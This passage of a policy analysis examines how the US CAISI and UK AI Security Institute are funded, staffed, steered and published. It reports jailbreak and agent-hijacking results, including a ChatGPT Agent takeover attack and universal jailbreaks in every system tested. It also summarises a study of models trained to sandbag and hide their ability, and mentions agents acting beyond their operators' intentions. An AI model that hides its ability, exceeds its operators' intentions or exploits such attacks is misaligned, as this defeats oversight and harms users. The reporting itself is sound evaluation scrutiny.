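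This was unusually generous in a budget that otherwise cut NIST severely. The administration wanted to reduce funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. It is therefore hard to argue that the government was trying to underfund its evaluator. But a ministry can steer an evaluator by giving it money as well as by withholding it, and this money came with a purpose. Gates and Szakal listed faster innovation, global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors before testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

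The $20 million ceiling in H.R. 9363 is $8 million below the President's request for the first year. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorised, but opponents can easily use a low ceiling to argue against doing so.

The administration's request still needs Congress's approval. The House Appropriations Committee reported its version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), on 15 May. The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than requested. In mid-June the two chambers were still working on separate versions. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. When Congress has not finished a full-year act by that date, it usually passes a temporary measure that holds agencies near their previous level. That would leave the centre with closer to $10 million than $28 million.

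Several larger figures are in circulation. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, described the $55 million as the centre's own allocation, although it covered all of NIST's AI work. The main figures are easy to confuse:

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre, fiscal 2026 | Ceiling set by congressional negotiators |
| $20 million a year | The centre, fiscal 2027–2032 | Proposed authorization in H.R. 9363 |
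| $28 million | The centre, fiscal 2027 | Administration's request |
| $55 million | All of NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | Minimum set by congressional negotiators |
| $73 million | All of NIST's AI work, fiscal 2027 | Administration's request |
| $100 million a year | The centre, fiscal 2027–2029 | Proposed authorization in the Great American AI Act draft |

### How many people work there

The centre's headcount is harder to establish because NIST's main budget tables count AI staff across the whole agency. NIST had 93 AI positions for fiscal 2026 and asked for 127 in fiscal 2027. The 34 new positions would presumably go to the centre, since it would receive all the new money. Applied literally, the 15-person cap in H.R. 9363 would block more than half of them.

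The 93 positions include people in NIST's other AI programmes, so the centre's own permanent staff must be smaller. The centre can borrow specialists from other agencies, but it still needs people to negotiate with developers, run the tests and check the results, and a few resignations could easily end a line of research.

The centre nearly lost many of its staff in February 2025, when the Trump administration included it in mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Probationary employees are mostly recent recruits and have weaker job protection. A new institute has many of them, so even a rule that applied equally across the government would have hit it unusually hard. The administration had also left the institute's staff out of its delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing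 about safety".

NIST's laboratory programmes went from 2,675 positions in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, a cut of about 8%. Full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one, rose from 2,218 in 2025 to 2,281 in the 2026 budget. NIST therefore seems to have cut mostly empty posts. Some of those posts may have been empty because staff had just left, so the figures don't show that the 2025 departures were harmless.

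### Four heads in two and a half years

Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser in Biden's White House, became the first director in February 2024 and left a year later, soon after Trump took office. In March 2026 the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented its work to NIST's outside advisers.

Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and left after four days. Officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had previously worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns could have stepped aside from decisions about Anthropic instead. It is reasonable to keep a developer's recent employees away from tests of its models, but much of the relevant expertise is in a handful of companies. The Commerce Department formally controlled the appointment, but the White House's objection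 seems to have ended it.

Chris Fall took over later that month and resigned in July. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and was advising the Deputy Commerce Secretary before he joined the centre. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, a temporary head was leading the centre while it negotiated access to unreleased models with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

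Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced Raman's Senate confirmation only two weeks earlier. NIST's director needs Senate confirmation, unlike the centre's director (House Science Committee, 2026), so Raman had more formal standing than either predecessor that year. Raman also had to run the rest of NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman seems to have had no successor by December.

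## What the US evaluator has examined and published

Since 2024 the American evaluator's public work has shifted from American models to Chinese ones. Its first two reports on named models, in late 2024, covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The next six all covered models from China. The centre's staff kept testing American models but published very little about them.

### How the agenda changed

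In May 2024 the institute set itself three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread safe practices among developers, and to support the organisations working on both. It intended to cover risks to individual rights as well as to public safety and national security. It argued, as the British founding paper had, that people would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it to be safe.

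The first visible change under Trump came in March 2025. Wired magazine reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a new version of their cooperative research agreements with the institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to offer, along with work on labelling AI-generated content. It asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

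NIST sent out the agreement, but its ideas seem to have come from the White House. The executive order Trump signed on 23 January 2025 called for AI free from ideological bias and made it national policy to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The agreement's wording is too similar to be a coincidence, and a health or energy department could have made the same edits after reading the order. The new agreement did not forbid research on fairness, but a university team that specialised in it had little reason to think NIST still wanted its help.

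Lutnick changed the agenda more when he renamed the institute on 3 June 2025. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and gave the centre a new remit. Apart from writing guidelines with NIST, it was to:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of dangerous abilities, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons
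- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and track the adoption of foreign systems
- look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology
- help to secure American dominance of international AI standards

The first task continued the institute's earlier work but no longer covered risks to individual rights. The last two probably came from the Commerce Department, which has long opposed foreign rules on behalf of American exporters. But Lutnick was hardly defying the President, since Vance had already criticised European technology regulation at the Paris summit in February.

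In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told the centre to test Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026) quoted this passage in a letter to Lutnick.

### What the public learned about American models

The American staff produced the two reports of late 2024 jointly with the British institute. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, they found that Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5%, slightly below the best comparison model's 35%. OpenAI's o1 solved 45%. They also found that publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. The Commerce Department published this embarrassing result about a leading American developer less than a month after the product's launch.

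In September 2025 the centre described its work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its staff had found two security flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have given an outsider control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The work was valuable, but the public learned of it only after the fix and could not use it to compare the product with competitors' products.

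American models have since appeared in the centre's reports mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. NIST's list of the centre's output shows no full report on an American model after the one on o1. The British institute has continued to publish such reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one and mentions an earlier one on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Both evaluators sit in economic ministries, so their placement alone cannot explain why the American centre has not done the same.

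### What the reports on Chinese models found

| Published | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
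| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China |

The first report on DeepSeek compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The American models did better on almost all of the 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

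Lutnick used the report to promote American products. *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a post in which he wrote that the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The findings about DeepSeek may well be sound, but they do not establish that foreign AI in general is dangerous, because the staff had tested one Chinese company's models and no French or Canadian ones.

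In its next report, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 93.1% of one set of mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8% and Opus 4 at 82.2%. This suggests that the staff were not simply looking for American victories. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0%, far behind GPT-5's 73.5%. When asked political questions in Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7% in English, so a censored model can look fairly open to an American who tries it only in English.

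GLM-5.2 provides the most detailed recent comparison. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
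| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

How GLM-5.2 compares with the American models depends on the test. It roughly matches them in science but has less than half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the kind of company claim that is rarely checked independently. The centre measured the model as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test whose problems it could not have seen in training.

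To compare models over time, the centre combines their results on many tests into one ability score. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For a lead of D points:

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(D/400)

A lead of 200 points therefore multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 3.2. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 76% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 had roughly the general ability of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

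GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in 10 trials of building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. No publicly available attack hijacked an agent built on it, and it was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

The comparison of safeguards is somewhat uneven. CAISI ran the downloaded Chinese models on its own servers but tested the American models through commercial services, with the developers' extra filters switched on. It acknowledged that results might differ on Z.ai's own service. The choice was still reasonable, because an attacker can also download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters. But the results are better evidence of how risky the downloaded model is than of whether Z.ai's engineers are more careless than Anthropic's.

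UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web pages. The assessment covered only hacking, where K3 was far behind. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

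The British and American testers also gave K3 ten attempts to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two best models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. With so few attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate from almost zero to about 45%. The testers nevertheless concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

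These reports are useful, including to businesses choosing a model, though their coverage is uneven. The centre has reported how often GLM-5.2 answers dangerous biology questions, but it has published no similar assessment devoted to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, which appear only as reference points.

### Forty evaluations completed, a handful published

The centre's figure from May 2026 is more than 40 completed evaluations. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* attributes that wording to NIST. By then the centre and its predecessor had published five reports covering seven named models. If each evaluation covered one model, the published reports covered fewer than one in five of the evaluations.

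NIST has not explained what it counts as one evaluation, so the true share could be higher or lower. Some of the models were unreleased, and publishing their weaknesses could have helped attackers or revealed a company's plans. But many of the American models the centre had tested must have reached the market by May 2026, which would have weakened these reasons for not publishing.

### The halt of June 2026

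On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary window for early access to models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that Trump had postponed the signing and that an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days for review, compared with 30 in the final version. According to McDermott's summary, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but not Commerce, 60 days to build its classified cyber tests. Lutnick's remit for the centre had given it the lead only on unclassified tests, so the President could move the most sensitive cyber work elsewhere without changing that remit.

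A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, officials worried that criminals or terrorists might use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

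Some secrecy is reasonable while flaws remain unfixed, but that would not justify withholding a general score for a model that millions of people already use. The British institute was still publishing such scores.

The first public objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the reports on DeepSeek for steering businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. He sent Lutnick only a copy, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

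Three weeks later, on 17 July, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it had completed on 8 July. The Kimi K3 report followed within a week. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start or relaxed the instruction after Budd's complaint; the dates fit either explanation.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick instead. In the letter, dated 13 August, he asked why officials had blocked the centre's model reports, why the centre had removed documents about its agreements with developers, and why two directors had left so quickly. He wanted answers by 1 September. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models.

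The GLM-5.2 assessment lacks the section on censorship that the centre included for DeepSeek and Kimi K2. The government may have wanted to avoid irritating Beijing, or a small staff may have dropped a slow test to finish sooner. The Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" allowed either. A wish to promote American AI is a poor explanation for the omission, because findings of censorship make Chinese products less attractive.

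The White House announced in early August that its testing framework was finished. If the pause was meant to last only until then, reports on American models should have resumed in the autumn, but none had appeared by December.

Since June the centre has published reports on Chinese models as well as guidance, but not reports on American models. ABC News' statement in November that it had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. NIST's list includes a report on GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released on 14 August. In the autumn the centre published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents while training and testing models, and in November it released the draft on measuring uplift. Guidance can help a company run a better test, but it does not show the public how any particular model performed.

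### A second boss in the White House

The President made the autumn's name change directly, through the "Super Intelligence" order. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a page about its AI work, long predates the order but was last updated the day after it. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* described as a body to coordinate federal policy and work with industry.

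The informal reporting line to the White House probably matters more than the name. The Associated Press report of this arrangement relies on two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. According to ABC News, critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

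An informal line of authority is harder to check than a formal one. If Lutnick ordered the centre to drop a test, a congressional committee could ask the department for the instruction. If the White House phoned the centre with the same request, there might be no document, and Lutnick could truthfully say that Commerce had ordered nothing.

Commerce helped create this situation. Lutnick reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre about two months before the halt. A minister who wanted to protect the centre's independence from the White House would not have made that offer.

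### The Anthropic restriction

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also controls exports of commercial technology. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government allowed only US citizens to use two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot check every customer's nationality may therefore find it simplest to suspend access for everyone.

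The restriction is evidence that an economic ministry will not always protect its industry. It came only days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. The American company lost customers as a result, and its Chinese rivals benefited. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 almost immediately afterwards, and by the end of the month *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reported that it led the rankings of open-weight models.

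The department's promotional mission is only one possible influence. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, when the company tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that the Defense Secretary responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The restriction could have reflected a real security concern, this dispute or both. There is no public evidence that the centre's tests led to it.

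Export controls affect the evaluator's relationship with developers. A company that gives the centre a model to test knows that another office in the same department can restrict the model's sale. This gives the company an extra reason to stay on good terms with Commerce, which could help the centre, but it could also make the company more guarded. If a test showed that an unreleased model was unusually good at hacking, the company might worry that the export office would see the result before the model went on sale. H.R. 9363's ban on using developers' information to regulate them might ease this concern.

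Commerce also has a stake in the results on Chinese models. It put Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025, and after the Anthropic restriction it had reason to hope that foreign customers would not find GLM-5.2 an adequate substitute. The centre reported that the Chinese model was behind, but by only four to six months. Nothing in the published scores suggests that anyone adjusted them, but readers still have to trust an evaluator whose parent department would have preferred a larger gap.

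### Which changes came from Commerce

| Change | Most likely source | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New terms for research partners, March 2025 | White House, through NIST | The wording follows Trump's January order |
| Duty to resist foreign rules, June 2025 | Commerce | Lutnick issued the remit, and the task is trade policy |
| Tests for Chinese censorship, 2025 | White House | The AI Action Plan ordered them |
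| No censorship results for GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Unclear | No public explanation |
| Classified cyber testing, June 2026 | White House | Executive order |
| Halt to public reports, June 2026 | White House | Press reports naming Cairncross |
| Restriction on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Probably Commerce's export powers, for unclear reasons | The restriction applied to foreigners |
| "Super Intelligence" name, autumn 2026 | White House | Executive order |
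| No full reports on American models since 2024 | Unclear | The gap began long before the halt |

The parent ministry's influence is clearest in the June 2025 remit and in the new terms for developers, which NIST attributed partly to directives from the Commerce Secretary. Most of the other documented changes came from the White House. A different parent ministry would probably have received many of the same instructions but might have resisted more of them.

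The last row of the table matters most and is the hardest to explain. When Cairncross reportedly told the centre to stop publishing, it had not issued a full report on an American model for almost 18 months. This may be partly because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish what they find, whereas developers lend their unreleased models on confidential terms. But the centre could have bought ordinary access to American models after their release, as it did when it needed them for comparison. It published scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in a report about a Chinese competitor.

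## The UK institute inside the technology department

The British institute spent its first two years and eight months in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work for the prime minister. The institute therefore published most of its work under a technology minister.

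### From taskforce to directorate

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, which was unusually good access for a small research team. He stayed on as chair when the Taskforce became the institute that November, but the institute was a directorate of DSIT, an ordinary division of a government department. A directorate has no separate legal existence, so its staff are civil servants and its agreements with companies are made by the government.

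The UK AI Security Institute has called itself "a mission-driven research organisation in the heart of the UK government". That description fits its origins as the Taskforce better than its legal position. No statute mentions the institute, so Burnham could move it without a vote in Parliament. Earlier ministers had likewise founded and renamed it by announcement.

### Who holds the levers

The institute's directors have no fixed terms. Oliver Ilott was director when the institute marked its first anniversary with *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung). By February 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. In November the directors were Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's adviser on AI, and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham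 from AI Security Institute* (2026). There is no public sign that any of these changes followed an unwelcome finding, but the rules would not have prevented such a change.

While the institute belonged to DSIT, it was also close to the Prime Minister. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a job that covered economic growth as well as national security. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government helps companies build data centres. Leung was therefore helping both to attract AI investment and to run the tests of AI companies' models. This probably won the institute attention and resources, but it also made testing harder to separate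 from promotion.

The institute's budget was about £66 million a year by 2025, many times the American centre's funding ceiling. Parliament votes money to whole departments, and ministers can usually move it between directorates. A large budget is therefore better evidence of ministers' priorities in a given year than of the institute's protection from them.

Ministers have also let the institute hire. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and more than a hundred by October 2026, according to Narayan's (2026) speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000 for the most senior researchers. More than half of that was a special allowance on top of a normal civil service salary, so the institute depends on the government continuing to make an exception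 for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it had recruited very well even though private companies pay more.

The institute publishes a research agenda, which lets outsiders see its priorities but not whether a minister asked for them. No law protects its publications. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to mislead ministers or Parliament, or to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. That protects the content of a finding but gives a researcher no right to publish it. Ministers or their offices evidently see some reports before the public does. When the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, Computer Weekly carried a prepared comment from the minister, Narayan, that its evidence would help to "unlock its benefits for growth, better public services and national renewal". The comment doesn't show that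 anyone changed the report.

The institute's weakest point is its access to unreleased models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Access returned after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that testing of the latest models was under way after work with developers and the US government. No British minister had ordered the interruption, and the institute had no legal power to end it.

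### The same minister for growth and testing

DSIT had a large agenda for promoting AI. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, made 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030 and the growth zones. It also recommended continued support for the institute. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, was responsible for carrying out the plan and answered to Parliament for the institute.

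Each of Kyle's agreements with AI companies combined the two jobs. On 14 February 2025, the day he renamed the institute, he announced a partnership with Anthropic. In a statement DSIT issued with the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could improve British public services, and promised to keep working with the institute on research and evaluation. In July 2025 Kyle signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services and more sharing of technical information with the institute. DSIT made a similar agreement with Google DeepMind that December.

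There is a sensible case for negotiating like this, because a minister who can offer a company a large customer and a quick planning decision has something to trade for early access to its models. But a company that disliked a report on its safeguards could complain to the same minister, who would be hoping for its data centre.

Ministers have tended to deny that the two aims conflict. In 2023 the chair of a House of Lords committee asked whether the government wanted Britain to be a hub for safety or to capitalise on AI's opportunities. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, replied that there "may be a false dichotomy", according to the UK Parliament transcript. He may have been right about most of the institute's work, because a developer usually gains when testers find a flaw before criminals do.

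The movement of people is harder to defend. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Clifford, who was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made. ARIA is separate from the institute, but Clifford had also written the plan that set DSIT's AI priorities and was now joining a company whose models the institute tests.

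### From Safety to Security

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at the Paris summit. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The announcement, reprinted by the aerospace and defence trade body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), described protection from crime and threats to national security as "founding principles" of Britain's approach from that day on.

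Kyle also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the 2023 plan had included biased outputs. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the change as a hint that Britain, like the United States, would rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, objected that the government was not addressing a range of harms it had promised to tackle.

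The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised a different worry, that the renamed institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as AI companies were moving into military work. AI Now argued that frontier models themselves have serious security weaknesses when used for military purposes. An evaluator that helps a defence ministry adopt these models may find it awkward to report that they are unfit for it.

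Kyle said in his defence that the institute's work would not change. Hogarth agreed, saying it had focused on security from the start. The earlier record largely supports them. The institute's first published tests, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not bias. Kyle therefore narrowed the institute's remit more than its testing. That still matters, because a future director who wanted to study biased models would now have to depart from a minister's stated policy.

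The new word, "security", described some of the institute's continuing work poorly. Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that British governments had used "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. "Security" usually suggests an attacker, but the institute went on studying whether people might lose control of AI systems that nobody had attacked. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) presents the new name as a sign of a broader mandate, which is difficult to reconcile with Kyle's remarks on bias.

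It is hard to attribute the change to DSIT's growth mission alone. Kyle connected it with growth, and his department's release said Britain was ready to "fully realise the benefits of the technology while bolstering our national security". But the government also wanted good relations with Trump, and Say noted in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that signs of ministers turning away from AI safety had already caused controversy. The Home Office, unlike a growth minister, also had an obvious reason to add a team on child abuse and fraud.

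### What the institute published after the change

The institute kept publishing awkward findings, which is the first test of Kyle's promise, although it often did not name the companies concerned.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models but did not name them. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of dangerous request, in every system it tested. The time an expert needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

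CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* took its headline from that last result. The same evidence supports a more negative headline, since every system remained vulnerable and protection varied between companies. A buyer choosing between two chatbots could not tell from the report which company had the weaker safeguards. The institute also avoided policy recommendations, which is normal for a scientific body and convenient for a government that has not decided whether to regulate.

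The institute's measurements have not always suited a government that wants people to adopt AI quickly. In its trends report, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling about every eight months. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that work the institute published in May 2026 had shortened this to five months, counting from late 2024, and that most of the newest models were above even that trend. In a year, the length would increase by a factor of about 2.8 at the earlier rate and 5.3 at the later one.

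The institute's 2026 reports on American models did name the developers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack, in three of ten attempts. The report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was more embarrassing, because the institute's experts needed only about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked. The institute published this while DSIT was OpenAI's partner under the 2025 memorandum.

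High hacking scores are less damaging to a developer than they sound, because they also show that its model is capable. The jailbreak is better evidence of the institute's independence, because it involved a failure in the product of a named company, OpenAI, which could gain nothing from the publicity.

The persuasion research is the clearest case of the institute continuing to study a social topic after its name changed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute, Oxford and elsewhere had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. They compared the views of people who had talked with a model arguing for a position to those of people who had no such conversation. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of prompt increased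 it by up to 27%. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate.

In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, another study by the institute and Oxford. It found that AI systems beat debate champions at changing people's minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are a harder test than a questionnaire because people had to part with money. The results are awkward for developers that sell chatbots to the public and for politicians, who may want to use such systems in their own campaigns. The research is about influence on voters, which the 2023 plan included under democratic harm, but a strict reading of "security" could easily have excluded it.

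Research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, grew after the renaming. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. The fund reached £27 million by February 2026, with support from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI. It brings more researchers into the field, but some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests, which makes this work a little more dependent on industry.

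*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), part of this research, tested whether one team could identify models that another team had trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their real ability. Reading the models' outputs was not enough once the models had been taught to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Briefly retraining a model on a correct answer brought out its hidden ability, though this could also mislead the testers about honest models. An evaluator that can only send prompts to a developer's servers can't use that method, so the quality of the institute's own results may depend on how much access developers grant.

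The government has also disclosed trouble at the institute. In a September 2026 statement on AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions, Narayan listed incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and "the AI Security Institute itself". The department could have protected the institute's reputation by mentioning only the companies.

This is a respectable record for an evaluator in a department charged with promoting growth, but it doesn't show which tests were never proposed. Bias is the only subject on which a minister publicly narrowed the institute's agenda, and the institute's major publications since then contain little about it.

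### What changed when DSIT closed

Ingham (2026), in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt*, reported on 20 July that technology leaders protested when they heard that Burnham might close DSIT. They evidently valued having their own department, but some critics thought it had been too close to them. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quoted Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed deference to American technology companies and AI hype among the department's faults, along with low morale and constant restructuring.

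Burnham divided the department's work among three other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services all went to the Cabinet Office. Research and emerging industries went to an enlarged business department, and online safety went to the culture department. A new AI Taskforce would lead work on AI strategy at the centre of government and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Its job differs from that of the similarly named taskforce of 2023.

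So the institute left an economic ministry, but its new department also promotes AI. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for persuading the civil service to use the kinds of models that the institute tests. Narayan, who attends cabinet as AI minister, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The combined mandate Kyle held as Technology Secretary has largely passed to Narayan and the Prime Minister.

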